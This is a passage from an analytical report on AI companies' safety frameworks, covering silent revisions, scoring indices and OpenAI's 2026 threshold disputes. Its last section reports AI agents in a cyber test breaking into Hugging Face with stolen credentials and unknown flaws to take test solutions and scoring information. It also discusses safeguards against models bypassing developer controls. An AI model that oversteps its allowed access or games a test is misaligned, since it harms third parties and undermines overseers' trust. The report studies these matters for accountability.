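Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has an extremely capable model, cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. The last condition is a possible trigger gap, because rivals keep their work secret and such evidence will often be lacking. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may not know which scenario applies. It may pause in other circumstances, but the policy does not require it to.

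| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmest consequence | Halt development at a Critical threshold | No release until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable | Delay development if clearly ahead of rivals |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by an internal group | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
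| How rivals matter | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones | Rivals' models count when judging the added risk | No promise to delay without a clear lead |

OpenAI's consequence is the firmest, but its trigger is harder to reach. Suppose a model does so much of a company's research that AI progress there runs at three times its former pace for a year. That would pass Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling, so Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of the risk, but it would have to delay only if it had a clear lead. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months, or a "superhuman research-scientist agent". If the model did not count as such an agent, it would reach only the High threshold, where the duty for self-improvement is to tighten security. Google DeepMind could go on developing the model if it considered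 its security adequate. So all three companies could continue their research without breaking a promise.

### Grading twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks to find out how common such weak promises are. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted to AI from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

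Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. The peer ceiling was 54 per cent.

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
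| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The low scores in analysis may partly reflect immature science. That excuse is weaker for governance, because companies can borrow practices from other industries. Even so, seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most also qualified important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which would make it hard for an outsider to identify a breach.

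Stelling and colleagues admit that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company that scored 10 per cent might run excellent tests it never wrote down, while one that scored 34 per cent might ignore its own rules. For the same reason, the peer ceiling shows that some company was willing to write each commitment, but it is weaker evidence that one company could carry them all out. Their grading standard also came largely from their own organisation, SaferAI, and companies that reject comparisons with nuclear power would dispute some of the criteria.

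The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent predates version 3.0 of its policy, which replaced much of the text in February 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have revised their frameworks since the study too.

### Measuring silent changes

A company usually publishes an account of each revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement. Zhu measured how many of the changes a reader could learn about from these accounts alone. The study, from September 2026, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting a commitment again each time it appeared in a new pair.

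Zhu's count of commitments included both promises about what a company will do and statements of what it already does. The coder looked for each commitment in the next version of the framework and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. New commitments had a separate category.

A change was material if it altered one of six things: the scope of the commitment, its trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what the company must do in response to a result. Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We will have outside experts test every model before release." Replacing "every model" with "our largest models" changes the scope, replacing "outside experts" with "our staff" changes who acts, and replacing "will" with "may" changes the strength. All three changes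 are material, but rewording that leaves all six things the same is not. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, the coder counted it as a weakening.

The coder then compared each material change with the company's account. For example, a company might drop outside testing for some models. If it writes, "We no longer require outside tests of every model," the change is announced. If it writes only, "We have updated our approach to outside testing," the change is partly announced, because a reader learns what the change concerns but not its direction. If it writes, "We have made the policy clearer," the change is silent.

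This gives two versions of the silent revision rate:

**Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes**

**Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes**

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 contained 86 material changes. The company announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 67 per cent (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only fully unannounced changes, is 31 per cent (27 of 86).

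xAI published no account of its four revisions, so only eight of the twelve pairs have a rate. Together, these eight contain 392 material changes, of which 64 per cent were silent on the strict reading and 30 per cent on the lenient one. The last column of the table leaves out new commitments.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them |
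|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

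Longer accounts did not help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had a lower strict rate. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned, although eight pairs are too few to be sure.

The most informative account of a revision is a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Anthropic's website links redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced the revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Without the redline, two of them would have counted as silent on the strict reading. But a redline marks important and trivial edits alike, and it doesn't show whether an edit strengthens or weakens a commitment.

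### Which changes companies leave out

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75 per cent of them weakened, removed or moved a commitment. That figure excludes the 173 commitments the companies added, so it does not measure how much weaker the frameworks became overall. With the additions included, weakenings, removals and moves make up just under half of all material changes. The count also gives each change the same weight, although removing a promise to pause training may matter more than adding ten promises to hold meetings.

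In the eight revisions with an account of the changes, companies left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which counts only changes whose subject the account never mentions, they omitted 33 per cent of the weakened, removed or moved commitments and 30 per cent of the strengthened ones. The strict reading also counts changes whose direction the account doesn't make clear, and the figures rise to 70 and 52 per cent. When companies did mention the subject, they were therefore less likely to make the direction clear if they had weakened the commitment.

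This weakens Zhu's case that decoupling explains the omissions, because companies did not completely omit weakenings more often than other changes. But vague descriptions of unwelcome changes are still consistent with decoupling. For example, Microsoft's list of changes included "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, when the company had gone from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve.

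Google DeepMind only partly announced an important change to its threshold for AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework set the threshold at the point where a model "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model "has been used" to speed up development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous levels.

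The old text gave "2x" only as an example, but outsiders could still measure against it. If AI progress ran at 2.5 times its 2020–2024 pace, a critic could have argued from the old wording that the model had passed the threshold. Under the new wording, Google DeepMind could reply that the increase was not substantial, or that the historical average was higher. The new wording also drops the word "can", so a model that could speed up research but has not yet done so no longer meets the definition.

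OpenAI's Beta framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and the company's twelve-item list of changes does not mention the difference. Meta also seriously weakened its policy, changing its response to a high-risk model from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", but its account stated the change plainly.

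Google DeepMind's version 3.1 added a lower set of thresholds and raised its security standard for misuse risks. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall. But Zhu found that, on the strict reading, all six of the weakened commitments in that revision were changed silently, compared with two of the ten strengthened ones.

### How reliable the figures are

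A language model coded the changes first, and Zhu, the only human coder, then checked the rows that were disputed or uncertain. All the models named in the study are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's own policy supplied two of the eight rated pairs. The results do not obviously favor Anthropic, but models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

Coders agreed well on which changes were material, but not on which ones the companies had announced. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, judging whether each change was announced, partly announced or silent. Their agreement with the final codes on this question was only 0.59 and 0.60.

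Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. They had little effect on the strict rate, which in the sample was 52 and 55 per cent under the other models' codes and 58 per cent under the final ones. The lenient rate has been less stable, falling from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent.

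The rates also depend on what counts as one change. If a company changes all six commitments in a section and announces two of the changes, a count by commitment gives four silent changes, but a count by section may give none. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. There is no similar study of other industries' rules, so nobody knows whether 64 per cent is unusual. The finding that a reader who relies on the companies' accounts will miss many material changes is fairly secure, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

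### The case for and against revision

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for loosening its unilateral commitments. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

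The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness and growth. Finally, some safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

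In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The argument depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. If they all ignored it, the pause would hurt the careful company a lot and might make the world little safer, but it would be worth much more if some followed. Anthropic says that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, which suggests that companies do copy one another. But publishing a framework is much easier than stopping work, so this is weak evidence that rivals would join a pause, and may be better evidence that they would copy a looser policy.

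Promises that depend on what rivals do can also weaken together. Suppose three companies each promise to keep a safeguard unless a competitor releases a similar model without it. If a fourth company that made no such promise releases one, the other three may then drop the safeguard without breaking their promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry in this way.

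AI companies generally have good reason to revise rules they wrote early. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were mostly chat programs, but by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and act on their own. A company that could never change its framework would keep running tests that no longer measured the danger. It might also make vaguer promises at the outset, for fear of being stuck with them.

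An if-then promise is meant to bind a company later, when the promise has become hard to keep. It may have little effect if the company can rewrite it at that point. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also decide whether a model goes ahead. The board must approve the changes in consultation with the trust, which is a real check, but one inside the company's own governance.

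Anthropic's 2024 revision shows how hard it can be to tell an improvement from a revision gap. That October, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its first policy in four small ways, including finishing a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This is a sensible reason, and the company says the lapses posed minimal risk. But the change also made the text fit what the company had done, and doubling the deadline went well beyond what a three-day delay required.

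Anthropic adopted version 3.0, by contrast, before its models reached the highest levels, so its conduct did not yet contradict the old text. The new version removed a conflict that Anthropic expected to face. Anthropic was open about the main change, which was dropping its unilateral promise to pause. But according to Zhu, it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

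Later versions have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Version 3.4 requires the company to mark where it has removed material from the public reports, but it also lets the company share the full text with as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic announced both changes in version 3.4. It also said that it had revised its threshold for automated research "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers cannot tell from that wording whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach.

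### Why an auditor needs the old versions

An auditor who compares a company's conduct only with its current framework can miss breaches of earlier, stricter commitments. For example, an auditor who checked Anthropic's evaluations in November 2024 against the new text would have concluded that the company easily met its six-month deadline, because it had completed the tests in little more than three months. But Anthropic had missed the deadline in force at the time. Outsiders know this because Anthropic reported it.

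To find a revision gap, an auditor has to date each decision, judge it by the version of the framework in force that day, and check whether a later version would have allowed it. That check can show only that the new text is closer to what the company did, so the auditor would still need evidence of why the company changed it.

A version number does not always identify a single text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework file under the same label or web address without giving the new text its own identifier. Two of these replacements contained material changes. Two auditors who downloaded the same version at different times could therefore reach different conclusions about the same decision, and both could be right about the text they read.

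Commitments also move between documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. In version 3.0 of its main policy, Anthropic moved promises about security audits to a similar companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. An auditor who read only the main policy might conclude that Anthropic had dropped those promises, although a weaker version survives in the companion document.

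New laws require companies to justify changes to their frameworks, but not to list every commitment they have changed, so auditors usually have to compare the texts themselves. This is not always possible. For example, Anthropic's compliance framework includes a detailed list of changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

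## Scoring companies against their promises from public documents

An auditor who has every version of a company's framework knows what the company promised and when, but still has to find out whether staff did what the company promised. The easiest way is to look for evidence in what the company has published, such as model reports, blog posts and security pages. Several groups score companies on this evidence, but a score of 50 per cent rarely means that a company kept half of its promises.

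### Turning eight promises into thirty questions

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- attack their own models in search of weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it;
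- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark images and sound that their AI generates;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society;
- apply AI to society's greatest challenges.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The White House text does not specify what would count as keeping the promises, so the researchers split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. The promise about risks to society, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Because "empowers" is still vague, the researchers required a company to name such a team and publish something indicating that the team had enough resources or authority. Only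 Google and Inflection met this requirement.

The researchers used only what companies had deliberately published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately answered all 480 questions, 30 for each company. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

The scorers initially disagreed on an average of about seven of each company's 30 answers. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people who answered yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the questions. If both scorers gave roughly as many points as the final scores contain, Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for chance agreement, would be about 0.5, below the usual minimum of 0.667. With this much disagreement, a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

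The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent (four points), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the promises. If so, their high scores reflect their existing practices more than any change the promises brought about.

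Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which cannot be right. Each company could earn three points, and the researchers report that none earned all three, so the five companies that scored could have earned at most ten of the 48 points, or 20.8 per cent. The discrepancy seems to come from Palantir. The text lists it among the zeros, but one table gives it all three points by default because it does not appear to develop frontier models. Those five companies earned eight points between them, or 17 per cent, and adding Palantir's three raises the average to 22.9 per cent.

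### What a zero leaves open

A company scored zero on a question if the researchers did not find enough public evidence. A zero could mean that the company had broken its promise, or that it had kept the promise but published too little about it. Salesforce, for example, had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear whether the exercises covered the risks named in the promise. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting.

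A more informative method is to count the unknown cases separately. Suppose a company has made N promises. Public evidence shows that it kept m of them, and for another u the evidence settles nothing. The rest are known breaches. The share of promises that the company really kept then lies between two figures:

**Lowest possible share = m ÷ N**

**Highest possible share = (m + u) ÷ N**

If a company made 20 promises, and documents show that it kept nine and broke three but don't show what happened to the other eight, then it kept between 45 per cent (9 of 20) and 85 per cent (17 of 20). If a rival also made 20 promises, and documents show that it kept eleven and broke eight, with one unknown, then it kept between 55 and 60 per cent. A scorer who gives zero for every promise without evidence would rank the rival higher, at 55 per cent against 45. But the first company has the better record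 if it kept at least four of its eight undocumented promises.

The published White House scores do not separate breaches from unknowns, but readers can partly do so. Seven of the 30 questions are about public reporting. A company that scored zero on one of these broke its promise to publish, unless the researchers overlooked a document or applied too strict a standard. The table treats all other zeros as unknown.

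| Company | Points | Breaches of reporting promises | Unknown | Possible share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 2 | 3 | 83–93% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 0 | 6 | 80–100% |
| Apple | 4 | 6 | 20 | 13–80% |

OpenAI outscored Anthropic, but their ranges overlap too much to tell which company kept more of its promises. OpenAI beats Apple even if Apple kept every promise it published nothing about, but only by one point. The actual gap is probably much wider, because companies like to publicise good work and Apple is unlikely to have kept all 20 of its undocumented promises. The main exception is security work, which a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about.

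### When a point is too generous

The lower figure is a true minimum only if the company deserved every point, and some points in the White House study were generous. Eight of the 16 companies received all four points for marking generated images and sound because they made no models that produce them. Those 32 points are an eighth of the 256 that the researchers awarded. Excluding these questions for those eight companies lowers the overall share only from 53 to 50 per cent, but default points can change a single company's score much more. Palantir has 14 points out of 30 in the study's detailed table, or 47 per cent, but seven of those points are defaults for promises that did not apply to it. On the other 23 questions, it scored 30 per cent.

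The researchers also gave companies credit for steps towards keeping a promise, even when they did other things that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. Wang and colleagues chose this rule to treat all companies alike, but they conclude that such broad promises may not be meaningful.

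Some of the evidence that companies had kept their promises consisted of further promises. OpenAI earned its point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic earned one for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had a programme to do so. Neither document is a record of anyone doing the work. Without such a record, the lowest possible share of promises kept is only the share that a company has plausibly claimed to keep.

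Scorers could avoid much of this by using four marks (kept, broken, unknown and not applicable) instead of two. They could also list conflicting evidence beside each mark, so that a reader who cares more about encryption than about partnerships could change Meta's mark. But four marks require more judgement than two, and the scorers already disagreed on a quarter of their yes-or-no answers.

### Indices that repeat the exercise

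The White House study was a single snapshot, but other groups publish new scores regularly. They do not all measure whether companies keep promises.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from safety frameworks to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute collected public evidence, including journalism, up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

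The panel could mark a company down for conduct that contradicted its policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but reviewers lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. This avoids one weakness of the White House study but makes the grades harder to reproduce. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Some indicators also have little to do with promises or safety practices, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

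Reviewers disagreed about what missing evidence means. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to assess on whistleblowing, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. Without a fixed rule for interpreting missing evidence, a company's grade can depend on which reviewers assess it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measures how much companies disclose, regardless of what they have promised. It has 100 indicators on matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the finished model. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and compiled the evidence themselves for six companies that did not. The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A zero is much less ambiguous here than in the White House study, because the index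 measures disclosure itself. The two studies are not fully independent, since they share two researchers and a similar method.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed, among other safety commitments, to publish a safety framework by a summit in Paris the following February. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of them had fallen short of at least one part of the promise. METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), were missing from the list. The list records only that a framework exists, so it doesn't distinguish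 companies that published on time from those that published months late.

| What scorers assess | Who scores | Evidence | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to the White House | Wang and colleagues | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Zero, whether the promise was broken or only undocumented |
| Safety practices | Seven experts chosen by the Future of Life Institute | Public sources and a survey, to June 2026 | Each reviewer decides |
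| Disclosure | Wan and colleagues | Companies' reports, or public information that the researchers compile | Zero, because non-disclosure is the finding |
| Seoul frameworks | The Midas Project and METR | Published frameworks | No framework means a broken promise once the deadline has passed |

These differences can reverse a ranking. IBM scored 53 per cent on the White House promises and was not on METR's list of companies with a framework, yet it had the transparency index's highest score ever. OpenAI led the White House study but came second to last among the six companies scored in all three editions of the transparency index. These results are consistent, because IBM can disclose a great deal about its training data without having a plan for catastrophic risks. But a company can usually find an index on which it scores well, so readers should check what each index measured before comparing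 scores.

### What happened after 2024

More recent evidence suggests that five of the six companies that scored highest in the White House study have since become less open. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by six, Anthropic's by five and Amazon's by two.

Part of the decline is probably due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition added new indicators and made several others stricter, according to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any disclosures. But Meta and OpenAI also fell relative to companies scored on the same indicators. Among the six companies in every edition, Meta dropped from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI dropped from second to fifth. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed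 before. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached a danger threshold. The White House commitments included no such pledge, so the 2024 scores could not have reflected this change. A company that scores well on one set of promises may therefore not keep another.

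Companies have made some progress on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, one of the weakest areas in 2024. Meta failed one of the two questions on this subject that year, but the 2026 index credits it with rewards that cover catastrophic risks. Outsiders know little more than before about how well companies protect model weights, the commitment with the worst score in 2024. The institute did not grade this protection in 2026 because companies rarely disclose enough, so the commitment was still largely impossible to check.

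The survey did produce some new evidence. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it admitted that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff widely use a model. The other companies may do the same or worse, but they avoided specific criticism by disclosing less, so an index that criticises only what companies admit gives them a reason to admit less.

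### Does scoring reward paperwork?

Companies can raise their scores by publishing more, without changing how they build or test models. When the transparency index first asked companies to submit reports, in 2024, the average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of the increase came from facts that companies had not published before. Three companies got about half of their points from these new disclosures. In 2025, too, companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher.

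Companies can also earn points by belonging to certain organisations. In the White House study, Amazon and Anthropic each got two points for sharing information because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. All 16 companies got another point for joining a government consortium, regardless of what they did in it. A large company with a policy department can collect such points more easily than a small one that spends its time on testing.

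But submitting a report does not guarantee a high score. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all submitted their own transparency reports in 2025 and ranked in the middle. Anthropic submitted none, yet the researchers found that it disclosed nearly everything OpenAI disclosed, as well as information OpenAI did not.

A better test would compare the documents with results that companies do not write themselves. The AI Safety Index allows a rough version, because one of its six areas, current harms, depends largely on independent benchmarks and reported incidents. Anthropic got a B- for both its safety framework and current harms, and Google DeepMind got a C for both. But Meta got a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which have published no framework, got a C- for current harms. xAI has a framework and failed on current harms. Among the nine companies, a published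 framework did not guarantee a better record. The comparison is weak evidence about the frameworks because they address catastrophes, while the benchmarks and incidents mostly concern more ordinary harms. The same experts may also have graded both areas.

Wang and colleagues answer the paperwork objection by arguing that it is reasonable to ask for published evidence. The companies made their promises in public, partly to earn public trust, and they control their own scores because they decide what to publish. They can also disclose useful information about security without helping thieves, since at least one company met each of the three indicators on protecting model weights. For example, a company could confirm that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how the programme works.

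This is a good argument for expecting companies to publish more, but it does not show that a company that publishes nothing has broken its promises. A company with a low score may fairly be called unaccountable even if it did all the work it promised. Expecting publication is also more reasonable for some promises than for others. Companies can easily publish red-teaming results with the dangerous details removed, but they may not have the right to release information they shared with a government in confidence.

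The content of companies' disclosures matters more than the amount. Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and the actions it has taken on each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. Such a page saves outsiders a long search, but it is still the company's own account. If each entry also gave the date of the work, the model concerned and the name of any outside tester, a former employee or the tester could contradict a false claim, whereas a statement that the company "takes security seriously" is too vague to contradict.

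## What companies did when models reached a danger threshold

Companies write safety frameworks for when a model reaches a capability threshold and they have to do something burdensome. OpenAI faced that situation more than once in 2026, and it published enough for outsiders to compare its actions with its promises. Those promises, set out in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework from April 2025, appear to have stayed the same throughout 2026.

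### February: a safeguard with a disputed condition

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report for its new programming model. According to the report, this was the first release that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The model had passed the company's cut-offs on three kinds of test: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and multi-step operations in a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but applied the rating as a precaution.

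For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and work on cyberdefence. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developers' intentions. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards.

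OpenAI replied that it had not needed them. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company said the duty applies only when a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

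The disagreement comes from the layout of a table in the framework, which gives each threshold a row with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy. According to the risk column, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's defences against every other risk. OpenAI treats that phrase as limiting the safeguards requirement to models that also have long-range autonomy.

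That reading has some logic, because a safeguard may be unnecessary if half of the risk it addresses is missing. But a drafter who wanted to limit a duty would normally put the limit beside it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Another table in the framework is ambiguous on this point. Its entry for long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical abilities in any category. This requirement could apply to every such model, or only to those that also have long-range autonomy.

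If the Midas Project is right about the text, OpenAI left a procedure gap, because it declared the rating and then skipped a step the rating required. If OpenAI is right, there may still be a trigger gap, because the model may have had long-range autonomy without anyone declaring it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

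OpenAI applied the High cyber rating because it could not rule out that level of ability, but it withheld the misalignment safeguards because the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. The two abilities overlap. According to the safety report, OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end, which is close to the framework's own example of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's tests did not settle whether the model could do this, because the simulated networks had no defenders who might have noticed and stopped an attack.

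The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI explained the rule in the model's safety report, which had much of the effect of a revision without changing the framework. An auditor who compared only versions of the framework would have missed the explanation.

It remains unclear how widely OpenAI was using the model internally and what protection against misalignment it had there. The extent of internal use matters because the duty concerns such use. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation under the state's new AI law.

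### July: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model, and on a more capable prototype. The agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to reach Hugging Face's production database, and took test solutions. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left its deployment safeguards off to measure the most the models could do.

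METR, the model-testing group, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the test was scored than for the answers.

The break-in raised the question of whether one of the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that threshold if it can do either of the following:

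- find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several outside experts thought a model had reached a danger threshold. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the prototype met the definition. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading led to the same conclusion, since the model had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he also saw room for dispute, because the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a more serious exploit, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

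The second condition fits the break-in better because it doesn't mention severity. The agents attacked a real company without human direction, and nobody had given them the goal of attacking it. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed advanced models can find "novel attack paths" in real systems. The framework is not precise enough to settle whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target, or whether one successful attack proves a general ability.

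The experts were alleging a trigger gap. When Fortune asked whether the models had reached Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. The post gives no rating for the prototype, the model Calvin had asked about.

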